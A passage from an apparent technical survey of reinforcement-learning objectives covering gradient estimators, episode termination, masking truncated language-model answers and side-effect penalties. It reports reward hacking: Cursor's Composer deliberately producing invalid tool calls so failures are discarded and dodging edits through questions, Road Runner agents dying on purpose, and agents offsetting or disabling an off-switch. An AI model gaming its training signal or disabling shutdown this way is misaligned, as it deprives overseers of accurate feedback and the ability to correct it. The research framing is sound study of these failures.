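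When the solver made two passes per time step, the approximate gradient typically pointed about 60 degrees away from the exact one. Yet the two did about equally well over 40 random problems when the same two-pass solver had produced the target motion. When a fully converged solver had produced it, the exact gradient did better on all 40. The experiment involved no contact, but it suggests testing a substitute gradient on the task itself, because its angle to the exact gradient poorly predicts how well it will work.

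### Combining the two estimates

Suh and colleagues proposed using first-order estimates where the return is smooth and zeroth-order ones near jumps. Their α-order estimate is

α × first-order estimate + (1 − α) × zeroth-order estimate,

with α between 0 and 1. The obvious way to choose α is to give more weight to the estimate with the lower variance. In the step example, however, the first-order samples have zero variance, so this rule sets α to 1 and trusts the wrong estimate completely.

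They therefore added a limit on the error. Let B be the distance between the two estimates, ε the uncertainty of the zeroth-order estimate, and γ the largest error the designer will accept. The method then requires

ε + α × B ≤ γ.

In the step example, B is 0.54, so α can be at most 0.09 when γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. If there are too few samples to bring ε below γ, the method uses only the zeroth-order estimate. The combined estimate succeeded in the momentum, friction and tennis tasks where the first-order estimate alone failed.

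In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments and examined how α behaved. They confirmed that empirical bias exists and that weighting by variance alone fails near jumps. But γ needed separate tuning for each task, and they used values from 0.005 to 100 million. With small batches, the method often fell back on the zeroth-order estimate even where first-order gradients were reliable and would have sped up learning.

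Their replacement, Discontinuity Detection Composite Gradient (DDCG), checks whether the gradients vary enough to explain the variation in returns. It trusts variance weighting only if

variance of gradients + margin ≥ 2(1 − c) × variance of returns / σ² − 2 × (mean gradient)²,

where the margin allows for sampling error and c allows for some departure from a smooth quadratic curve. For the step at θ = −0.2, the returns have a variance of 0.022. With c = 0.3, the right side is about 3.1, while the gradients have no variance at all. The test fails, and DDCG switches to the zeroth-order estimate. If every attempt in a batch misses the button, the returns do not vary either and the test cannot detect the step, but the zeroth-order estimate would also be zero in that case.

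With c fixed at 0.3, DDCG matched or outperformed the α-order method on the original tasks, and it worked about equally well for any c from 0.1 to 0.9. In the stiff pushing task, both methods set α close to the values given by variance weighting alone. Onoda and colleagues concluded that stiffness in this task caused noise instead of the bias they expected.

They then tested standard control tasks, including Ant with contact 10 times as stiff as usual and the one-legged Hopper with contact 50 times as stiff. The α-order method did no better than ordinary variance weighting. The best results on both robots came from a version called IVW-H, which sets a separate weight for each time step and action dimension and does not detect jumps. In these tasks, then, the main obstacle was variance, not empirical bias.

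That result may not extend to a hand searching for an object. Walking and hopping robots touch the ground repeatedly, so most batches contain informative contacts. A hand that starts far from a button may not touch it at all during a batch. Every return is then the same, and neither variance weighting nor a test for jumps can extract a signal.

### Bundled Contact Gradients

Bundled Contact Gradients, published in September 2026, applies randomized smoothing only during hard contact. Aditya and colleagues used it to train a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to imitate recorded human motions of running, jumping, fighting and dancing, each 15 seconds long. The method works as follows:

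1. At each control step, the program checks whether any contact force exceeds 400 newtons, which is more than the robot's weight. If none does, the simulation continues normally.
2. If one does, the program makes ten copies of the robot's state. It randomly shifts the position of the contacting foot by about 1 cm and its velocity by about 2 cm/s in each copy, and adjusts the joints to match.
3. All the copies carry out the same action, each with stiff contact.
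4. The program averages their positions and velocities at the end of the control step, and uses this average to compute the reward and the next action.
5. After two control steps, the program discards the copies and continues the simulation from the average.

To update the policy, training works backward through the simulation and averages the derivatives from the copies, so an extreme derivative from one footfall has less influence. The method is part of Short Horizon Actor Critic (SHAC), which differentiates through a short stretch of simulation, here 32 control steps, and uses a learned estimate of later rewards.

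Aditya and colleagues present this as a way to smooth gradients without softening the simulated contact. Each copy keeps stiff contact, but the simulation continues from the average of the copies' states, which may be a state that no copy reached. If half the copies have a foot on the ground and half have it in the air, the average puts the foot somewhere in between. The method therefore slightly changes the simulated motion as well as the gradient.

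Stiff contact is harder to train with, but in their tests it led to fewer falls. They trained policies at three levels of stiffness, always with the bundling method, and ran each policy five times per motion in MuJoCo. The robot fell in all 20 runs at the softest setting, 16 at the middle setting and none at the stiffest. During training, the feet sank 11 to 14 mm deeper into the ground than in MuJoCo at the softest setting, and about 3 mm deeper at the stiffest.

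SHAC stalled at a low reward without bundling, but with it reached rewards comparable to those of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm based on zeroth-order estimates, and needed less than a tenth as many samples. The table shows how far the robot's body parts were from their intended positions after transfer to MuJoCo, averaged over five runs.

| Motion | SHAC with bundling | PPO |
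|---|---|---|
| Run | 34.1 cm | 42.8 cm |
| Jump | 18.6 cm | 18.0 cm |
| Fight | 13.5 cm | 34.3 cm |
| Dance | 18.5 cm | 19.0 cm |

PPO had a slightly lower position error on Jump, but its policy kept both feet on the ground. Averaged over the whole motion, position error hardly distinguishes a robot that jumps from one that doesn't. If it were the training objective, it would have slightly favored the wrong policy here. A separate measure of whether the feet left the ground would show the difference.

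The policies trained with bundling also performed the motions on a physical G1 without further training. Aditya and colleagues describe this as the first such transfer from a differentiable simulator to a real humanoid. The evidence is qualitative (videos) and doesn't include a comparison with PPO on the physical robot.

### Why bundling needs finite stiffness

Bundling averages derivatives, so it is a first-order method and cannot recover a true jump. The simulator therefore turns contact on gradually, by multiplying the contact force by

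s(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κd)),

where d is the depth of overlap, negative for a gap, and κ is the stiffness. As κ grows, this curve approaches the step function, for which every derivative sample is zero.

At κ = 300, the stiffest setting in the tests, the factor rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over about 15 mm if d is in meters. For a foot right at the surface, random shifts of about 1 cm put roughly half of the ten copies in this range, where the derivative is informative. With κ = 30,000, the range would be only 0.15 mm wide, and all ten copies would miss it about 94 percent of the time, so training would again suffer from empirical bias.

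Bundling also doesn't help before the robot makes contact, because it begins only after a large contact force. The gradual contact law provides some signal before contact, but not from far away. At κ = 300, the factor is about 0.05 at a gap of 1 cm and 0.0000003 at 5 cm. Aditya and colleagues name handling objects with the hands as future work. They also warn that tasks with sustained hard contact could make the method need more computation than PPO, since the simulator would run extra copies most of the time.

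### When smoothing changes the best behavior

Following an unbiased estimate of the smoothed objective's gradient leads to the best behavior under noise, which may not be the best behavior without it. Sometimes this is an improvement. For example, the arm has no best gap without noise, because it earns slightly more the closer it passes to the vase but loses 1 if it touches it. If each centimeter closer earns 0.01 and the noise is 1 cm, the smoothed objective has a clear optimum at a gap of 2.7 cm. But the best gap depends on the noise, and it shrinks to 3.5 mm when the noise is 1 mm, although the vase is just as fragile.

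Smoothing can also create a wrong preference. Suppose a robot earns 1 if it places a peg within 1 mm of a slot, 0.3 if the peg rests on a wide ledge, and 0 otherwise. The original objective ranks the slot first. With 5 mm of noise, a robot that aims for the slot succeeds only 16 percent of the time and averages 0.16, so the smoothed objective ranks the ledge first. With 1 mm of noise, aiming for the slot averages 0.68, and the original ranking returns. The ledge may be the sensible choice if the robot really has 5 mm of noise when deployed, but if that noise exists only in training, smoothing has reversed the designer's correct ranking.

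Reducing the noise during training can correct such a reversal, as long as the policy has not already settled on the ledge and stopped getting a signal from the slot. Li and Chou (2026), in *Certifiable Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes*, instead plan with smoothed contact, bound the resulting error and compensate for it. They can therefore guarantee safety and task completion under the original, unsmoothed contact model. In tests that included pushing and rotating objects, their method also came closer to the goal than the alternatives.

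Smoothing cannot create a preference that the reward lacks. If a gentle landing and a slam both earn 1 even under noise, the average return is 1 for both and its slope is zero. Both gradient estimates are correct, and training still does not push the arm to land gently unless the designer adds a tie-breaker. Noise that makes fast-landing glasses bounce off target breaks the tie only because the reward already penalizes a glass in the wrong place. The same noise would not discourage a slam that cracks the glass but leaves it on target.

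Physics can also erase the difference between starting conditions. In an example from Shu and colleagues, a ball dropped from any of several heights comes to rest at the same place on a table. Its final position contains no information about the height, so a reward that depends only on that position is the same for every drop, and no method of differentiation can distinguish them.

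## What happens to reward when an episode ends

An agent receives no reward after an episode ends, so it benefits from ending the episode if continuing would lower its total reward, and loses out if continuing would raise it. For example, an agent that loses a point per step benefits from stopping. Designers often choose the reward per step for another reason, such as encouraging speed, without noticing that it also makes ending the episode more or less attractive.

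### Ending as a hidden reward

Suppose a robot loses 1 per step and earns 10 for reaching a goal 20 steps away, and a crash ends the episode. Without discounting, reaching the goal returns −20 + 10 = −10, while crashing on the first step returns −1. The objective wrongly ranks crashing above reaching the goal, by a margin of 9. A crash penalty of 5 would leave the ranking unchanged, and a penalty of 10 would reverse it.

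If the robot instead gains 1 per step, reaching the goal returns 30 but wandering for a 100-step episode returns 100, so the reward now wrongly favors stalling. With no reward or penalty per step, reaching the goal returns the most, but fast and slow routes return the same amount. A penalty of 0.1 per step favors faster routes and still makes reaching the goal better than crashing, because reaching the goal returns 8 and crashing returns −0.1. The safe range of penalties depends on the distance to the goal, so if the goal were 200 steps away, any penalty above about 0.05 per step would favor crashing again.

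In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward raises all returns equally and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The constant matters when episodes end only because the agent's behavior determines how long each episode lasts.

Designers of walking tasks use this effect deliberately by adding a survival bonus. In the Ant environment, the robot receives a bonus of 1 for each step it stays upright, with its torso between 0.2 and 1 m above the ground. By default, the episode terminates when the torso leaves that range, and the software truncates it after 1,000 steps. A robot that falls at step 100 therefore misses about 900 in bonuses. Before version 5, the software also gave the bonus on the step when the robot fell. With the default settings, this added only 1 to an episode's return, but the Farama Foundation reports that correcting it made learning faster.

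A survival bonus can also favor standing still. Suppose a one-legged robot earns 1 per step for staying up and another 1 for hopping forward. Over 300 steps, perfect hopping earns 600 and standing still earns 300. A beginner with a 1 percent chance of falling at each hop lasts about 95 steps on average and earns only 190. Perfect hopping earns the most, so the objective's optimum is correct, but standing still earns more than clumsy hopping, and training can settle on it. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, saw this in the simulated one-legged Hopper, which in some undiscounted training actively stayed in place and collected the bonus.

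### Learned rewards and absorbing states

The same bias can enter a learned reward. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a state and action came from an expert's demonstrations, and the policy's reward increases with D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the first acts as a survival bonus and the second as a penalty on every step, whatever the expert did.

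They tested how much this matters by using the first formula with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. Every step earned the same reward of about 0.69, which carried no information about the expert. On Hopper, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a policy trained to copy the demonstrations directly.

In a task that the agent should finish quickly, the same bonus does harm. Kostrikov and colleagues describe an expert that moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator comparing the two gives D = 1/2 for the first move and 2/3 for the move to the goal, so the rewards are 0.69 and 1.10. The backward move earns nothing, because the expert never made it. With γ = 0.99, the returns are

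expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44.

The learned reward wrongly ranks the loop above the expert's route, even though the discriminator has made no error. The expert's route would rank higher only if the reward for the first move were less than about 2 percent of the reward for the last.

The repair is to stop assuming that the time after the end is worth zero. Kostrikov and colleagues add the terminal state, which they call an absorbing state, to both the expert's and the policy's recordings, marked by an extra input, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If r(end) is that reward, the return from the last step T becomes

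r(last step) + γ × r(end) / (1 − γ).

With the untrained discriminator, every step would earn 0.69 both before and after the episode ends, so every policy would return 69. The reward would no longer have a hidden bias toward survival, and training the discriminator could then make it favor the expert's behavior.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the repair on a simulated arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People had demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality. With −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the arm failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, but with the repair it learned quickly.

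One limitation is that all endings lead to the same absorbing state, because every input except the marker is set to zero. A crash and a success therefore earn the same reward afterwards, and their rewards can differ only in the steps before the end. A designer who writes the reward by hand could use a separate absorbing state for each kind of ending.

### Truncation treated as termination

Mistaking a truncation for a termination can badly distort what training maximizes. Suppose the shelf-stocking arm earns 1 per step indefinitely and γ = 0.99. The true value of any state is

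1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

Many algorithms learn this value by moving their estimate toward a target equal to the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. If the code treats a cutoff as a termination, it leaves out the next state's value, so the last state's target is 1 instead of 100.

The error spreads if the arm cannot tell how much time is left. The same state then sometimes has a target of 1 and sometimes one that includes the future, and the estimate settles in between. If the cutoff comes on one visit in 100, the estimate V satisfies

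V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V,

which gives V ≈ 50, half the true value. In effect, the discount factor has dropped from 0.99 to about 0.98.

This error can reverse the ranking of two behaviors. Suppose the arm could spend 40 steps reorganizing its workspace, earning nothing, and then earn 2 per step instead of 1. The true value of reorganizing is about 134, against 100 for carrying on as before. With the faulty targets, reorganizing is worth 45 and carrying on is worth 50. The designer's objective was right, but the code trains the arm on a different one, which wrongly ranks carrying on higher. If the arm can tell which step it is on, the targets omit all reward after the cutoff, so behaviors that differ only in their effects after that point get the same value.

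Pardo and colleagues repair this by using the following target, where s′ is the next state and V(s′) its estimated value:

- at a termination, r
- otherwise, including at a cutoff, r + γV(s′).

The software must set s′ to the state in which the episode stopped, because the first state of the next episode has nothing to do with what the arm just did. If that state has its correct value of 100, the last target is 1 + 99 = 100, which is also correct.

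In a small grid world, reaching one corner earned a reward of 50 and reaching the opposite corner earned 20. Each move had a penalty of 1, and episodes lasted at most three steps. Agents with standard training always went to the nearer corner, while those trained with the repair learned to go to the more valuable one, even when it was too far away to reach within a training episode. Hopper, trained with the repair on episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. In a third task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. After training on 50-step episodes, the repaired version reached far more targets in 1,000-step tests than the standard one.

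The repair depends on good estimates for states near and beyond the cutoff. If every episode starts in the same place, the agent may never visit those states. Pardo and colleagues therefore suggest varying the starting states.

Some time limits are part of the task, and counting rewards after them would be a mistake. For these tasks, Pardo and colleagues give the policy the remaining time as an input. This improved performance and stability in many of the 19 standard control tasks they tried. The input also lets a policy change its behavior as time runs out. In one example, a car must reach an exit before a deadline. Waiting in a queue is safe but slow, while overtaking is faster but has a 10 percent chance of a collision. The policy learned to choose between them based on the time and distance left.

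### Consequences after the last scored step

If the objective only counts reward up to the time limit, correct code leaves out any reward after it. Pardo and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, where it receives a penalty of 1 per step. The best policy is to stay in the first state until the last step and then jump, which earns the reward without any penalty.

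If the costs continue after the episode and matter to the designer, jumping on the last step is the wrong choice. With γ = 0.99, counting those costs makes the jump worth 1 − 99 = −98, compared with 0 for staying. If the jump earned nothing, the objective would score jumping and staying on the last step equally, which would leave the choice open.

Hopper behaved similarly when its episodes lasted 300 steps and its policy could observe the time. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained some distance but would have led to a fall if the simulation had continued. Pardo and colleagues compare this to a photo finish. The lunge makes sense in a race of fixed length, but not for a robot that should keep walking. The policy that could not observe the time did not learn to lunge, but its training was much less stable when later rewards were not discounted, so withholding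 the time is a poor fix.

A better fix is to move the last scored step past the consequences. The designer could run the glass task for another 50 steps after the arm lets go and give the reward only if the glass is still on target at the end. The reward would then account for a glass that topples slowly, but not for damage that lasts beyond the new endpoint, which needs its own penalty. If the robot continues working after the episode ends, the designer can instead add the estimated value of the final state, as in the fix for truncation.

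Scoring can also continue after an apparent ending, as in the video game Road Runner. The player controls a bird that earns points for eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote, and dies if the Coyote touches it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learned to die on purpose. Dying at a precise moment made the agent repeat part of Level 1, where it earned more points than on Level 2, and losing a life did not reduce its score.

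When an agent plays Level 2 badly, the score wrongly ranks dying above continuing. Saunders and colleagues call the behavior a local optimum that a human player would never get stuck in. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so small improvements there may not make up for the points the agent gives up on Level 1.

An obvious fix is a large penalty for dying. Saunders and colleagues tried one that exceeded the highest return by 15,000, so that an agent could never gain by dying. The agents died much less often, but the death rate did not appear to approach zero. Survival now came first in the objective, so the remaining deaths were a failure of training.

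Saunders and colleagues also tried blocking fatal actions. A person watched the agent for 4.5 hours and intervened before each death, and a neural network then learned to take over. An early version seemed to work until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent found a new way to die. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The network probably did not recognize the danger in that unfamiliar position. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels and retrained the network. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any blocking. The score still rewarded dying on Level 1, so the agent could still gain from any death the network failed to block.

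### Attempts removed from training

A training program can also discard an attempt so that it has no further influence. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two cases at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from how users respond to its work, and the company can release an updated version every five hours. Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured commands that read files or run programs.

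At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to produce invalid calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded attempts never received a negative reward.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and Composer succeeds on 90 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If it tries everything, its average reward is 0.1. If it breaks its calls on all the hard tasks, those attempts are discarded from the data and the average rises to 0.8, although the share of tasks it completes falls from 55 to 45 percent. The designers' intended ranking was correct, but discarding the attempts made breaking calls on hard tasks score better than trying them.

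Training can make broken calls more likely without rewarding them directly. When an honest attempt fails, the update makes it less likely and other responses more likely. Training never makes broken calls less likely in this way.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. In the example, the average reward for breaking the hard calls is then −0.1, which is worse than the 0.1 for trying everything.

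In the second case, Cursor discarded nothing. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. If a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, asking has a higher expected reward than editing when the edit has less than an even chance of success, and the two tie at even odds. Preferring to ask is wrong when the request is clear and the user wants an attempt.

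Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, so counting every question as a failure would have been wrong. But Jackson and colleagues explain that the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited, and that editing would have dropped sharply without intervention. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the editing rate, but they don't give the new formula. In the example, subtracting 0.4 from the reward for a question would lower the chance of success above which an edit is worthwhile from 50 to 30 percent.

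Discarding attempts is safest when the policy cannot influence which ones are discarded. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), which trains small language-model agents, leaves out some runs that failed because of faults in the environment, which are mostly outside the agent's control. It also leaves out runs with formatting errors, to avoid penalizing every sound step in a long run for one mistake. But an agent can cause formatting errors, so this filter has the same weakness as Cursor's. IndustReal's filter, which dropped episodes with too much overlap between parts, also depended on something the policy controlled.

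### Answers that exceed the length limit

Language models that reason before answering sometimes reach a length limit before they finish. Training can either penalize the truncated answer as a failure or mask it, leaving it out of the update. A penalty gives the same reward, −1, to sound reasoning that was cut off and to an answer that repeats one sentence until the limit, so the objective ranks them equally.

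*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used masking to avoid penalizing sound reasoning. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30 to 36. Another change brought the score to 38, and a gradual length penalty then raised it to 41. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and rises steadily to 1 at the limit of 20,480. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer within the limit always outscores a wrong one.

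Masking has a drawback that these scores do not show. If the program ignores unfinished answers, the objective becomes accuracy among finished answers, so two models with the same accuracy on finished answers tie even if one hardly ever finishes. Suppose one model finishes 80 percent of its answers and gets half of those right, while another finishes 10 percent and gets 90 percent of those right. The masked objective wrongly ranks the second model higher, 0.9 to 0.5, although the first answers 40 percent of all questions correctly and the second only 9 percent.

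Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) proved in *EasyPPO* that PPO training can follow this altered objective. PPO trains an actor, which produces answers, and a critic, which predicts their average reward. It makes an answer more likely if its reward exceeds the prediction and less likely if its reward falls short. If truncated answers are left out of both networks' training and the critic is accurate, the expected update is exactly the gradient of the average reward among finished answers.

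Training a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 programming problems with a 32,768-token limit confirmed the effect. The reward among finished answers rose, but the share of truncated answers approached 100 percent and the overall reward stayed low.

One fix for truncated answers is to mask them when training the actor but keep them when training the critic. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question, of which two are correct, two are wrong and four are truncated. Correct answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0. A critic trained without the truncated answers predicts 0.5. Subtracting that from the rewards gives +0.5 for each correct answer and −0.5 for each wrong one, which cancel, so there is no overall push toward finishing. A critic trained with the truncated answers predicts 0.25. The correct answers then get +0.75 each and the wrong ones −0.25 each, which add up to +1, so training makes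 finishing more likely.

In general, the repaired update is

gradient of average reward among finished answers + (V(finished) − V(all)) × gradient of log P(finish),

where V(finished) and V(all) are the average rewards of finished answers and of all answers, and P(finish) is the probability of finishing. The second term favors finishing as long as finished answers earn more on average.

Keeping the truncated answers for the critic did not by itself make training reliable. In the programming task, the best test score rose from 12.9 with no masking to 13.9, but two of three runs collapsed. On AIME 2024, the best score fell from 64.1 to 60.7. With two further changes to how the critic learned, none of the three programming runs collapsed, and the best scores rose to 14.8 in programming and 65.5 on AIME 2024.

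Other experiments found that masking can lengthen answers. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that masking increased the share of answers over the limit, possibly because many of them were repetitive and nothing discouraged the repetition. After its developers went back to a negative reward, any sudden rise in truncation quickly reversed. *VL Norm* (2025) found that on a number puzzle, masking gave the longest answers and a gradual penalty the shortest, and that neither improved performance.

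The length limit may explain much of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking truncated answers with giving them a negative reward at each stage of training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Masking clearly helped at a limit of about 8,000 tokens, where roughly 30 percent of early answers were too long. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 and nearly gone at 24,000. At 32,000, the negative reward worked better, with scores of 71.4 against 70.2 on AIME 2024 and 48.0 against 45.1 on a programming test. A short limit cuts off many sound answers, so penalizing them adds a lot of noise. A larger share of truncated answers probably deserve the penalty when the limit is long.

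When many answers exceed the length limit, either giving them no reward or masking them can leave training without a signal. *DLER* (2025) gave overlong answers no reward, and early in training all 16 answers earned zero on about half of the questions. Like *DAPO*, it replaced questions whose answers all earned the same reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which masking removed most of the batch and left too few answers in each group to compare. Many of the masked answers were legitimately long, so raising the limit solved the problem.

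Masking only some truncated answers is a compromise. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code and masked a random share of the answers that reached the length limit, had not been judged incorrect, and did not end by repeating the same 128 tokens. When they masked every truncated answer, performance improved quickly and then declined rapidly. Selective masking was more stable and ended with higher scores. It still pushed the model toward longer answers, and at a masking rate of 30 percent, answers grew about as fast as when every truncated answer was masked.

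## Penalties for side effects and irreversible actions

Making an episode long enough to include an action's consequences helps only if the reward depends on them. A longer episode won't stop a robot arm from breaking a vase if the reward doesn't depend on the vase's condition, and a designer is unlikely to think of everything else the arm could damage. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty that discourages side effects without requiring the designer to list them.

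Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give such penalties a common form. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(present state, baseline state),

where the baseline state is the one against which the penalty compares the present, d measures the distance between the two, and β sets how much that distance matters. When two behaviors tie on the task reward, any positive β makes the less disruptive one strictly better, so the penalty acts as a tie-breaker for things the designer never considered. If the side effect also saves time, the task reward wrongly prefers it, and β must be large enough to outweigh the saving.

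Penalizing irreversible actions is less simple than banning them, but it allows an agent to break eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues use this example to argue for a penalty, because the reward for an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, whereas the few seconds saved by walking through a vase are not worth the penalty for breaking it.

### Measuring lost options

One way to measure distance is to ask how hard it would be to get back. Let R(x, y) be the reachability of state y from state x, meaning the highest probability with which any policy gets from x to y. A discounted version counts a state N steps away as γᴺ, so a slow return counts as a partial loss. The unreachability measure is then

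d = 1 − R(present state, baseline state).

This measure is itself flat. Its maximum is 1, and every irreversible action reaches that maximum, whether it breaks one vase or a hundred.

In the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, even the safer push to the right is irreversible in this sense. The agent can push the box back later, but it then stands on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement. The penalty for that push is therefore 1, the same as for trapping the box in a corner, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them. Because each step slightly reduces its reward, the agent prefers the shorter path, which leaves the box in the corner.

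Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, counts all the states that the agent has put out of reach:

d = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline state, s) − R(present state, s)).

Suppose the glass can stand on the left or right of the shelf and the vase can be whole or broken. The arm can move the glass either way but cannot mend the vase. While the vase is whole, the arm can reach all four states. Breaking it makes the two states with a whole vase unreachable, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. Moving the glass incurs no penalty. If breaking the vase opens a shortcut worth 0.1 and the penalty applies once, the arm avoids the shortcut when β exceeds 0.2. With discounted reachability and γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.4975β for breaking the vase and 0.005β for moving the glass.

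In the box puzzle, pushing the box down traps it in a corner, so relative reachability penalizes that move more than pushing the box right. In tests, agents trained with the relative reachability penalty kept the box out of the corner, while those trained with the unreachability penalty did not.

Relative reachability still adds little penalty for further damage when a task requires several irreversible steps. Suppose an agent earns 1 for an omelette that takes three eggs, and breaking the vase again saves 0.1. The eggs and the vase can each be whole or broken, giving 16 states. Breaking the eggs makes 14 of them unreachable, and breaking the vase removes only one more. The penalty is therefore 0.875β for the omelette and another 0.0625β for the vase. The agent spares the vase only if β exceeds 1.6, but making the omelette with the vase intact is worthwhile only if β is below about 1.14,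 so no value of β produces both an omelette and a whole vase.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost options by how well the agent could still pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest expected return the agent could get on it after taking action a in state s. Their method, attainable utility preservation, subtracts

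λ × (sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|) / (sum of Qᵢ(s, do nothing)),

where λ plays the role of β. Suppose there are four auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the arm does nothing, and two of them need a whole vase. Breaking the vase changes the total by 20 out of 40, so the penalty is 0.5λ, as in the shelf example.

Dividing the penalty by the total attainable value helps with the omelette. If each of the 16 states is an auxiliary goal, breaking an egg or the vase halves the value still attainable. Ignoring discounting, each break adds a penalty of 0.5λ, and for any λ between 0.2 and 0.67 the agent makes the omelette without breaking the vase.

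The formula also penalizes gains in the ability to pursue other goals. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent about to be switched off could gain a great deal by disabling the switch. A penalty that counts only losses would permit this, and the designers would then find it harder to correct a faulty reward. But counting gains also means penalizing an arm that could glue the vase back together for doing so. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalizing gains can hinder desirable changes.

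The auxiliary rewards in the experiments were random and carried no information about which side effects mattered. Five of them were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues infer that an action that damages one goal tends to damage many others, including the goal the designer intended.

The same formula can discourage the agent from finishing the task. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent cannot pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing is λ, so the agent gets 1 − λ for finishing and never finishes if λ is greater than 1.

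### Three baseline states

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. The task reward is the same for both routes, so the penalty determines which one the agent prefers. Because eating the sushi is irreversible, a relative reachability penalty with this baseline wrongly favors taking the dish away from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

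An inaction baseline avoids this by using the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can encourage offsetting, in which the agent achieves its task and then undoes the result. In a second environment, the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so saving it creates a difference from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for that difference at every later step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. The task reward is the same whether the agent keeps the vase safe or puts it back, so the penalty makes the agent wrongly prefer putting it back.

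Turner and colleagues' stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. After the agent lifts the vase off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

The table gives Krakovna and colleagues' results for penalties with discounted reachability.

| Distance measure | Baseline state | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
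|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Yes | No | No |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The unreachability penalty with the starting state as its baseline passes the sushi test only because the agent can't restore that state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always 1 and doesn't affect the agent's choices.

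The baseline also affects how large β must be. The threshold of 0.2 in the shelf example holds if the penalty for the vase applies only once, as it does with stepwise inaction. With either of the other two baselines, the penalty applies again at every later step. If 50 steps remain, the total penalty is 25β, and the threshold drops to 0.004.

In Turner and colleagues' own five gridworlds, attainable utility preservation passed every test, while relative reachability with an inaction baseline failed the offsetting test and disabled an off-switch. They expected relative reachability to pass too if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. In these small environments, the choice of baseline mattered at least as much as whether the penalty was based on reachable states or auxiliary goals.

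### Delayed effects

A one-step comparison can miss delayed consequences. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. Just before it lands, doing nothing would not save it, so the stepwise baseline also contains a broken vase.

The off-switch test shows how large the error can be. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, although staying on is worth 250 more than being off. Turner and colleagues' version without a model of the environment failed the test for this reason. The version that passed used inaction rollouts. These predict what would happen over several steps if the agent acted once and then did nothing, and compare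 that with doing nothing throughout.

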